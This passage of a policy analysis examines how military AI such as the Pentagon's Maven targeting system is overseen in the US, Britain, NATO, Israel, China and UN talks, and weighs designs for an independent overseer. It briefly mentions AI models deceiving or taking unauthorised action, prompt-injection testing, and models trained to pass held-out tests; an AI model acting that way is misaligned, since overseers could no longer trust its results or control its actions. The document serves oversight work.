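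The evaluation team comes closest to an overseer. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) required the defense secretary to set it up by 1 June 2026. The head of the CDAO leads the team, and its members come from the armed services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. The team must write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, by 1 June 2027. The secretary then has until 1 January 2028 to assess every major AI system. For Maven, that deadline falls almost two years after the start of the Iran campaign.

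A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports the department's operations or other work, and a breach would have serious effects. Maven easily meets these criteria, but a specialised targeting model with 40 users would not, however many strikes it influenced. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

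The section does not give the team power to halt a system or say what happens to one that fails its assessment. The team's purpose also includes the "enablement of the rapid development or procurement" of AI, so it would promote the technology while judging it. One useful provision, which earlier temporary bodies lacked, requires the secretary to name a successor inside the Pentagon six months before the team closes on 31 December 2030. The successor will report to Congress every year for three years. The secretary could choose a strong, independent office or hand the work to the people who run Maven.

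Section 1534 is mostly about adopting AI. It requires the CDAO to form a task force by 1 April 2026 to expand the use of sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. The task force ends on 1 January 2030. Sandboxes could help testers, but Congress gave as much weight to familiarizing ordinary employees with AI.

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the steering committee must prepare policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including ways for humans to override it. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. They had to set it up by 1 April 2026, must meet at least every three months, and must send Congress a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027. The law gives the committee no staff or budget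 of its own and ends it on 31 December 2027.

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had established none of the three. What they called a "governance subcommittee" is almost certainly the steering committee described in the law. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of that committee by 30 June, although Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on it in March. Nothing public since August suggests that any of the three has started work, but this is weak evidence because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce them. It does require the secretary to brief the defence committees within 30 days of creating the evaluation team, so their members can find out by asking.

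A late start is worse for these temporary bodies than for a permanent office, because their closing dates are fixed. Congress gave the steering committee 21 months, and by the beginning of December 2026, eight of those months had passed. If the committee first meets in January, its report will be due within weeks. Officials who don't want a temporary body can therefore reduce its working time by delaying its creation.

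For now, assurance has fallen to the CDAO's Responsible AI Office. The office began to build clearer testing processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. Any remaining staff have to keep up with eight suppliers of advanced AI models on the Pentagon's most secret networks, up from one before May.

### Contract terms as a check

The number of suppliers grew after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk over its limits on fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Kane and Chaudhry read Anthropic's position as implying that the government could not be trusted to use the technology lawfully and appropriately. The Pentagon held that the government alone should decide.

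The government also had a practical worry that a supplier able to switch off a model could do so during a war. Under Memorandum 11, contracts must prevent companies from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, and limits any waiver to one year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes this provision to cover companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

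Contract limits were never strong oversight. A company that cannot see how a classified unit uses its model can hardly tell whether the unit follows the terms, and the terms end when the contract does. Anthropic had some leverage in February because so few companies could supply the most secret networks. Now that eight suppliers are available, a refusal by one matters much less. However the courts rule on the supply-chain label, a company that wants Pentagon business now has good reason not to ask for limits at all.

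Still, a contract limit was one of the few checks that did not depend on a Pentagon official's willingness to apply it. Kane and Chaudhry agree that private companies should not make such decisions, but think the government would have a stronger claim to be the only judge if it could test what it buys. The department does not let suppliers decide how it uses a model, but it currently relies heavily on their own benchmarks to judge how well the model works.

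### Are the existing guardrails enough?

Radha Iyengar Plumb, who used to run the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former senior Pentagon policy official, have argued that worries about the system are overdone. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote that delays over military AI partly reflect a misunderstanding of the Pentagon's guardrails, which include human oversight and clear accountability, and which the Trump administration had embraced. They feared slow adoption more. They criticised placing the CDAO under the research office because it would add bureaucracy, not because it would weaken oversight.

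Their argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where several senior officials must approve a system and Congress hears about exceptions. It is weaker for software like Maven. They described the Pentagon's command tools as "validated" and accurate enough to save lives, but gave no figures. They wrote in August 2025, before the Barrier Removal Board existed and the Iran campaign took place. Kane and Chaudhry object that too few people are left to apply the existing rules, and the staffing of the test office and the Responsible AI Office supports their view.

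| Part of the system | Legal basis | End date | Protected money | Staff and leadership | Right to see and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven program office | Deputy secretary's memo | None, but Maven may move again | A request for the system; none known for oversight | A director whose job is to expand Maven | Can see and stop, but runs the system |
| Reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon directive | None; yearly review ordered | None known | Senior officials with other full-time posts | Can block an autonomous weapon, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
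| Barrier Removal Board | Defense secretary's strategy | None known | None known | Not public | Can waive checks |
| Responsible AI Office | Part of the CDAO | None known | None known | Depleted | Develops tests; no known power to stop |
| Evaluation team | Act of Congress | 31 December 2030, then a successor | None in the section | Head of the CDAO; no public sign of a start | Writes standards; no power to stop |
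| Sandbox task force | Act of Congress | 1 January 2030 | None known | Created by the CDAO; no public sign of a start | Promotes test environments; no known power to stop |
| Steering committee | Act of Congress | 31 December 2027 | None | Senior officials with other full-time posts; no public sign of a start | Advises and reports |

Virginia Burger, of the Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that Maven is now "in as permanent a position as a program can get" in the Pentagon. Congress must still fund it each year, and a later secretary could cancel it. But the Army's agreement with Palantir can run until the summer of 2035, whereas the evaluation team, if it exists, will close in 2030 and the steering committee in 2027. The bodies with no end date are the ones that a Pentagon leader can close or redirect with a memo.

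## How do other countries and international bodies oversee it?

Outside the United States, several permanent bodies deal with military AI, but most can only advise. Britain has published the most about its arrangements, and China has published very little. NATO bought the same software as the Pentagon, and Israel made its target-producing unit permanent. No international body can inspect a targeting system or order a country to switch one off.

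### Britain's officers and ethics panel

The main British rules cover more than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it covers software that only proposes targets. It marks compulsory steps with the word "must", but a cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" and asks organisations that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. A team could apparently miss a compulsory step for some time without penalty. The ministry can also rewrite the document without a vote in Parliament. It promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

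Seventeen organisations under the UK Ministry of Defence, from the Army to a state-owned steelmaker, have each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer submits a yearly statement that their organisation follows the policy, with evidence an auditor could check. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officers do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for deploying them. An officer could therefore confirm that the Army has a procedure for testing a targeting model without knowing how often the model is wrong. The officers are senior leaders in the organisations they report on, so this is closer to self-assessment than to outside oversight.

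The same report describes the effort as at a "formative stage", and the officers' biggest shared problem was a shortage of qualified people. The rule that comes closest to a power to stop projects is that novel, risky or contentious uses of AI may need approval from very senior officials or ministers. The word "may" allows an organisation to decide that its own project is none of these.

Outside experts advise the UK Ministry of Defence through the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which dates from 2021. Its members include academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and the director of a disarmament group. The panel is not a formal board and has no decision-making authority, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. That page lists the ministry's second permanent secretary as chair. But the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show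 that at the December 2025 meeting the chief scientific adviser was standing in for a different official, and that the ministry had yet to confirm a future chair. The meeting was the panel's first since February and only its eleventh in about four years, and members asked to meet more often.

Alex Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the panel that a wrong output from decision-support software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. He concluded that safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the software. Panel members added that software used long before the targeting stage can influence a strike without anyone noticing, and they wanted forces to record which AI systems had contributed to a decision. An overseer of Maven would want that record, but the panel has no right to demand it.

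The UK Ministry of Defence is buying targeting software. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that 26 companies have four-year contracts to work on Asgard, a programme to help British forces find and strike targets faster. The ministry has said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". According to War on the Rocks, the government that took office in 2026 has since strengthened its commitment to military AI. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the secrecy, the reliance on contractors and the weak safeguards.

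Parliament provides a more independent check, though an occasional one. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons and told the government to proceed with caution. The government replied that its approach was already cautious. The committee was set up only for that inquiry and closed after its report, so it could not follow up. The House of Commons Defence Committee is permanent and can question ministers, but it has to cover all of defence.

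### How states review new weapons

Britain also has a legal duty that the defence ministry cannot cancel by itself. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon, and it also covers weapons bought from abroad. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, and a government that wants to leave must give a year's notice. The United States and Israel have not joined, though both say they review new weapons.

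Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the British reviews. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops could use it in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. If they find that every use would be unlawful, the project should end. This is probably the strongest power to stop a project in the British system, and it applies before a weapon reaches troops. But the lawyers work for the ministry, which does not normally publish their conclusions.

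Few states seem to have a standing review process of this kind. Published counts put the number at about 20, but this figure is uncertain and may be out of date because the protocol does not require states to share their reviews or even to announce that they have done them.

AI fits poorly into the legal review that a 1977 treaty requires. States can disagree about whether software that proposes targets is a "means or method of warfare" or ordinary office software. If lawyers do review it, they have to ask whether anyone could use it lawfully, which is a low bar. Software that mislabels four objects in ten could pass, provided that an analyst checks every label before a strike. The lawyers would also have to decide which updates are large enough to need a new review. The treaty duty is about as permanent as oversight can be, but an approval may apply to a version of the software that has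 since been replaced.

### NATO's review board and its purchase of Maven

NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to put the alliance's six principles for responsible AI into practice. Each of the 32 members nominates one expert. NATO describes the board as a forum that produces toolkits, standards and advice. Member countries can ignore these products. The people who run AI projects inside NATO fill in periodic self-assessments. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the adoption of AI, and its published functions do not include inspecting or halting AI systems.

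The board's most important planned product was a certification standard. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) announced that work had begun on 7 February 2023 and should finish by the end of that year. McDermid's 2026 commentary, *Encoded Bias*, still describes NATO as developing the certification framework. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy promises more standards, review processes and testing, but its published summary does not mention the board.

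NATO bought Maven much faster. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the agency that buys NATO's software, reports that the alliance took six months from outlining the requirement to completing the purchase on 25 March 2025. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the allies agreed to consider a single supplier. Task Force Maven, a team of eight, then connected 15 other systems to the software in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

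Maven did need approval from one body that could have refused it, the NATO Security Accreditation Board. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and that the board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Arnel David, the American colonel who directs the task force, said this allowed NATO to use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". Like the Pentagon's security approvals, this accreditation does not test the software's accuracy.

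NATO's announcements of the purchase and the milestone do not mention the Review Board. The board may have given advice in private. Maven's managers may also have completed a self-assessment, in which case the people introducing the system would have judged their own work.

NATO could oversee Maven more closely if its members wanted to. David told another AFCEA audience that the alliance owns its data, keeps the system on its own servers and controls every update. An overseer inside NATO might therefore be able to read the logs without asking Palantir, and could delay an update until someone had tested it. Keeping up with the users would be harder. They had built nearly 50 applications on the platform by the spring of 2026, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. Certifying the software NATO bought in 2025 would provide little information about the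 applications users build on it.

Pressure on the programme has come mainly from national governments and parliaments. The Dutch House of Representatives called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. Both were mostly concerned about dependence on an American company. Still, a parliament that can refuse to fund a system has more power over it than an expert board whose advice is not binding.

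### Israel's permanent target unit

In Israel, the permanent body produces targets. The military set up its Targets Administrative Division inside the intelligence directorate in 2019, partly because the air force had run short of targets in earlier campaigns in Gaza. Its hundreds of soldiers use AI to produce targets full-time. In early November 2023, the military said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days of war and credited the division's round-the-clock work. There is no public sign that the division has closed.

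Permanence could make such a unit more careful. It can build up files in peacetime, when analysts have months to check who lives in a building, and its staff can learn from old mistakes. But commanders can easily count the targets it produces and not the ones its analysts rightly reject. Without an equally strong reviewer, a permanent unit is likely to get better at producing targets rather than at rejecting bad ones.

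Israel's military says that its analysts must independently check every target the software proposes, and that legal advisers help approve planned strikes. Military lawyers have some protection from commanders because the military's chief lawyer follows the attorney general's guidance on legal questions. In 2006 the Supreme Court required an independent investigation after each targeted killing of a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. Since 2014 a fact-finding body has examined suspected violations and passed its findings to the chief lawyer, who can open a criminal investigation.

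The public record doesn't show whether any of these reviewers examines the software itself. The military has not published how many proposals its analysts reject, and the 20-second reviews reported for Lavender suggest that some people on the list received very little scrutiny. The fact-finding body investigates incidents one at a time, so it could identify a mistaken strike but miss the pattern of errors in the model behind it.

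### What can be established about China

China's constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, overall responsibility for the armed forces and makes him answerable to the National People's Congress. In practice the Communist Party controls both the army and the congress, so the congress is not an outside check. By early 2026, investigations had sidelined nearly all the commission's other members, leaving few senior officers in a position to question him.

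It is much less clear who is accountable for AI below that level. The commission has departments for equipment and for military discipline, but Beijing does not appear to have named one that assesses AI, or to have published test results or an account of a system that failed. Such a body may exist in secret. China has joined Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons. Its diplomats have spoken favourably of national reviews but have not explained in any detail how China conducts its own.

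China's diplomatic papers show more about what it is willing to ban. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that can be switched off would escape the ban, and few armies would want any other kind. The papers are evidence of China's negotiating position, but outsiders can't infer from them how Chinese officers treat targets recommended by software.

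### A UN group that lives by renewal

The UN's main talks on the subject take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts to handle most of the discussions. The group has no permanent mandate. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the parties have repeatedly decided that its work "is to continue". The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a renewal.

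The group also has very little time. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists ten days of meetings for 2026. The parties set those dates in a meeting that lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Even so, the experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's Review Conference in November, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They left open whether the rules would be binding.

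The Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without settling that question. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries had proposed to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

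Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may now recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both have a point, because the group has a firmer task than before but any party can still block a binding result in 2028.

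The conference was also supposed to review how countries apply the existing treaty, which was the part of its job that most resembled oversight, but disputes over procedure prevented this. A new protocol would not necessarily help with software like Maven, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and not decision support. The treaty also has no inspectors to check whether countries describe their weapons accurately.

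### Summits and resolutions

Decision support has received more attention at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Each produced a document that countries could endorse without accepting legal duties. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document. In Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each depends on a government offering to host it.

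The Dutch government also launched the Global Commission on REAIM, a temporary body of outside experts, in 2023. It published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The commission could recommend rules to governments but had no right to see their systems.

No single country can block a vote at the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. In October 2026, according to Anews, 163 states backed a call in one of its main committees to negotiate an instrument. The Netherlands and South Korea have sponsored separate resolutions on military AI more broadly, which led the UN to collect governments' views and hold informal discussions. None of these resolutions is binding. A majority could still move the negotiations out of the consensus-based treaty, as states did in 2013 when they adopted the Arms Trade Treaty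 by a vote, but the countries with the most advanced military AI could then decline to join any resulting agreement.

### What the atomic energy agency can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a very different kind of body, has existed since 1957 and has its own statute, its own budget and about 2,500 staff. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, install cameras and seals, take samples and compare a country's records with what they find. They have something definite to count. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb, and checks whether that much is missing.

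| Body | Standing or temporary | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ethics panel | Standing, but meets rarely | What the ministry shows it | Nothing |
| British weapons review | Standing, under a treaty duty | Details of new weapons | An unlawful weapon, before use |
| NATO Review Board | Standing | Self-assessments | Nothing |
| Israeli fact-finding body | Standing | Evidence on individual incidents | Nothing directly; can lead to a criminal investigation |
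| UN expert group | Temporary, renewed by consensus | What governments choose to share | Nothing |
| REAIM summits | Temporary, one host at a time | What governments choose to share | Nothing |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Standing, with its own staff | Nuclear sites and records covered by agreements | Nothing directly; can report a country to the Security Council |

Even this agency cannot force a country to comply. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009 and went on building weapons. But the inspectors do provide early and fairly reliable evidence, which governments can act on if they agree to.

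The agency also has almost no role in how nuclear-armed states manage their weapons. Its inspections are meant to show that other countries are not diverting civilian material to make bombs. In the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, it can inspect only civilian facilities that those governments have offered. It has never checked an American launch procedure or a Russian warning computer. A close copy for AI might inspect commercial data centres, but it would leave oversight of Maven and the Israeli target unit to their own governments.

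## Which designs could combine permanence with speed?

Since no international body can inspect a targeting system, an overseer with real power has to come from the country that uses it. In the United States, researchers, advocacy groups and senators have proposed several ways to check military AI as it changes. By early December 2026, none of these proposals had become law, and few would give anyone outside the Pentagon's leadership the power to hold back a faulty model.

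### Test centres outside the Pentagon

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent test centres in universities and federally funded laboratories. Kane spent nine years at the office of the special inspector general for Afghanistan, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Both could be expected to favour outside checks, but they also want the armed forces to use more AI. They argue that testing would speed adoption, because commanders use only systems they trust.

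The centres would use classified data from real operations to measure how accurately software recognises targets compared with human analysts. They would try to make each new version of a language model invent facts or obey instructions that an enemy could hide in a document, an attack called prompt injection. They would also run exercises at the pace of a real campaign to see how closely operators examine the software's proposals. These exercises would be hard to repeat every few weeks because they need trained soldiers.

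Kane and Chaudhry suggest building on MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already evaluate classified systems. That would avoid a long wait for security clearances. But the Pentagon sponsors both, and Carnegie Mellon worked with the original Maven team under a cooperative agreement. Direct funding from Congress, with a duty to report the results, would make it easier for them to publish unfavorable findings.

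The methods also need work. Kane and Chaudhry admit that such methods barely exist, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published only draft guidance on automated tests of language models. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a national security AI institute at a university, but the institute's job is to train people and do basic research.

Kane and Chaudhry would keep these tests separate from security accreditation. To speed up accreditation, they would provisionally approve fast-changing software to run on military networks, where security staff would monitor it continuously. This makes sense for security, because staff can look for signs of an intrusion while the software runs. But a wrong target label may attract no attention until a missile has hit the wrong building, so somebody needs to test accuracy before the software goes into use. Separate teams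 could do the two jobs at the same time, and passing one check wouldn't count as passing the other.

The proposal is weakest on enforcement. Kane and Chaudhry write that a model with no proven accuracy "has no business in a targeting cell", but they don't say who would keep it out. They want the defense secretary to make testing capacity one of the Pentagon's priority AI projects, with its own budget and two years to show results. The under secretary for research and engineering would review its progress every month, so the project would depend on the official responsible for spreading AI.

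### What the bills would do

Congress could supply the missing authority through the annual defense policy act (NDAA). The Senate's version for fiscal 2027 would write the reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A defense secretary could then no longer drop them by rewriting the directive. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic behind its target selections.

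The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses could be especially useful, because the public rarely hears about errors that somebody caught in time.

Most of this text came from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on two of the Senate's defence panels, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee wants more AI as well as firmer rules. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

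The bill would make the operational test office responsible for testing whether these systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon also asked to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Unless Congress rejects the cut, the test office will have even fewer people to carry out its expanded legal duty.

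The House version puts more weight on adopting AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft would train staff in AI, speed up the use of new models and update policy on autonomous weapons, but would not strengthen human control. In another statement, ARI found no clear standards for testing. ARI was commenting on drafts, and the House may have changed the text before voting.

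Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds one useful provision in both versions of the bill. It would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government use and share a contractor's technical data for its own purposes, which could help an outside tester. But the provision is part of legislation on repairing equipment and may not cover a commercial AI model.

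A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, deals more directly with software like Maven. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it in June. Its list of "high-consequence" uses includes fusing intelligence and recommending targets for lethal operations. Before such a system could be used operationally, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met eight requirements, including realistic testing, a legal review, a list of known failure modes, and logs good enough for an investigation.

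The Pentagon would have to tell the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of such AI. In extraordinary circumstances, it could instead tell them up to 48 hours afterwards. The committees would have no veto. The duty covers a category, not each version, so the Pentagon could give notice of targeting software once and then replace the model many times. The official who approves a system could be Emil Michael, the under secretary whose staff run Maven.

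The bill's incident rules apply to companies that supply large general-purpose models designated by the defense secretary. A company would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, a foreign attempt to access it, a compromised supply chain or tampering with its data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or newly discovered dangerous behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action. Reports would go to Michael's office, and the secretary would have another seven days to notify the armed services committees. Congress might therefore hear about a theft ten days after the company discovered it.

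These rules concern security more than accuracy. A model that began to mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers would not clearly count as an incident, and neither would a strike on the wrong building. The rules cover only large, general models, so they might not apply to a small vision model at all. The repository in the Senate's defence bill would be better at recording ordinary mistakes.

A proposal by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, deals more directly with updates. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, it would require a new review whenever a weapon's AI is significantly modified and would protect people who report misuse. Someone would still have to decide which modifications are significant.

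Any of these bills, including Gillibrand's, will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig reports that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate has not debated its own version, because a vote to begin debate failed that month. Staff have been negotiating a compromise since September. By early December the talks were in their final stage, and leaders were reportedly considering joining the bill to one that funds the government, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

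A final defence act is still likely, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), but Representative Adam Smith has said he is unsure whether President Trump would sign it. Democrats could start again in January with control of the committees. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so new limits on the Pentagon would still require Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

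### Guardrails from outside groups

In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to put safeguards for safety, ethics and legal duties into the defence act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The elections were less than two weeks away.

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that must react at once. Five seconds might give an operator time to stop a drone that was obviously attacking the wrong vehicle. But even the 20 seconds reported for each person on Israel's Lavender list left little time for a check. If the five-second minimum also applied to targeting software, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in about 83 minutes without breaking the rule.

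ARI also wants suppliers to prove that a system meets certain standards before the Pentagon awards a contract. They would record the results on a "model card", a standard document that lists the tests, the training data, the known ways the system fails and its suitable uses. The card would be valuable to an overseer, but each new version of the model would need its own, because a card that described only the model in the original contract would soon be out of date.

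ARI lobbies for rules of this kind, so it has a reason to present new legal text as progress. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, it takes credit for helping to save the section of last year's act that required the Pentagon's evaluation team.

### Checks inside the software

Annett and Giordano think a human veto comes too late once an AI has proposed a strike, so they favour building governance into the command software. For example, the software could be programmed to propose a building as a target only if a recent image supported the file on it. That check would take less than a second and would work as well on the thousandth target as on the first. It might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

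But somebody has to decide how recent the image must be and whether the software can recognise a playground. If the same model both proposes and checks targets, it may make the same mistake twice. A later update could also unintentionally weaken the check.

A built-in check therefore still needs an outside examiner. The examiner could test the software by planting outdated files, as with human reviewers, and repeat the test after each update. The target-selection records proposed in the Senate's defence bill would help the examiner see why the software had missed a planted file.

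### One update and four designs

Suppose a targeting system already in use receives a new detection model every three months. The March version finds more missile launchers than the December version, but it also mistakes more snow-covered fuel trucks for launchers. The headquarters wants to use it immediately. If a war is under way and the enemy has begun to use decoys that fool the December version, waiting is also risky.

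Basic testing can be quick. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84 to 80 percent, testers would need to try each version on about 1,450 labelled objects, which software can process in minutes. Collecting and labelling the images takes much longer, especially for unusual conditions such as snow. Testers also have to keep the images from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to pass. One practical reason to have a permanent body is that it can build up a secret stock of images and reuse it every three months.

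Nobody has used any of the four designs below to oversee military AI, so how they would handle the March version can only be inferred from evidence about related bodies.

### A permanent core with temporary teams

Congress could create a small office by law, with its own budget, cleared staff, test images and the power to hold back a version of an AI system. The office would hire temporary teams for particular problems, drawing them from universities or from the test centres that Kane and Chaudhry propose.

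The core staff would test the March version within a day or two and notice the extra false launchers. They could then bring in specialists in winter imagery for a few weeks. Meanwhile, the head of the office could allow the March version in places without snow and keep the December version everywhere else. The defense secretary could overrule this decision, but only in writing and with a copy to Congress.

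In wartime, the office could release the version after a one-day test, on condition that analysts checked every snow-covered launcher against a second source. The emergency approval would expire after 30 days so that it did not become permanent by neglect. This would work only if the office had people on duty day and night.

There is some evidence for both parts of this design. Maven's first team borrowed expertise quickly, and permanent inspectors then made it write down methods that it would otherwise have lost when staff left. The core would be vulnerable to cuts like those made to the operational test office. It would also need full-time leaders. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the busy officials who head the Pentagon's committee on future AI may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority and a narrower role.

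### A sunset clause with mandatory review

A sunset clause can apply to the overseer or to the permission to use a system. Opponents can wait for an overseer's mandate to expire, but when a permission expires, the people who want to keep using the system have to present evidence to renew it.

Gillibrand's bill would prohibit autonomous weapons outside its list of exceptions unless Congress approved each one by name. Each approval would expire after three years, and to renew it, the secretary would have to certify that the system had stayed within its approved limits. For a targeting model that changes every three months, one approval would cover 12 versions. A four-month permission tied to each version would suit such a model better.

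The office that runs the system would probably test the March version and apply for permission, unless the law named an outside tester. Nobody would have to order the December version out of use, because its permission would end in April. But if the paperwork were late, the headquarters could lose both versions. Knowing this, officials would be tempted to renew permissions without looking closely. In wartime they almost certainly would, since no commander would accept a targeting system that stopped working on a set date.

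The Pentagon's overdue update of Directive 3000.09 suggests that a review date achieves little if nothing happens when officials miss it. Reviews can also loosen the rules. Michael told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", and he expects such policies to change more often. He had serious reasons, including the need to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz and to intercept missiles within 90 seconds of launch.

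### A director with a fixed term

Congress could instead give one person a long term, as it did for the director of Naval Reactors. An eight-year term would span 32 versions of the targeting model and at least two presidential elections.

The director's engineers would test the March version, and the director could hold it back the same day without consulting a committee. A director who had seen dozens of updates would probably know where the supplier's models tended to fail. In wartime this would be the fastest arrangement, because the commander could settle the matter with one phone call. But it would depend heavily on one person's judgment and courage.

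Naval Reactors is good evidence for long tenure, but copying it closely would make one person responsible for both building and checking the AI, so Congress would have to separate the two jobs. A long term also may not protect the director from being fired by the president. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give that protection to the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who ran the agency alone.

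### A joint committee of Congress

Some members of Congress want a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses. On 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Similar rivalry between committees helped to end the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

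A committee modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could not test the March version itself. Its staff would rely on government auditors, the operational test office or outside laboratories for that. But the Pentagon would have to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members would receive the test results and could question officials in closed hearings.

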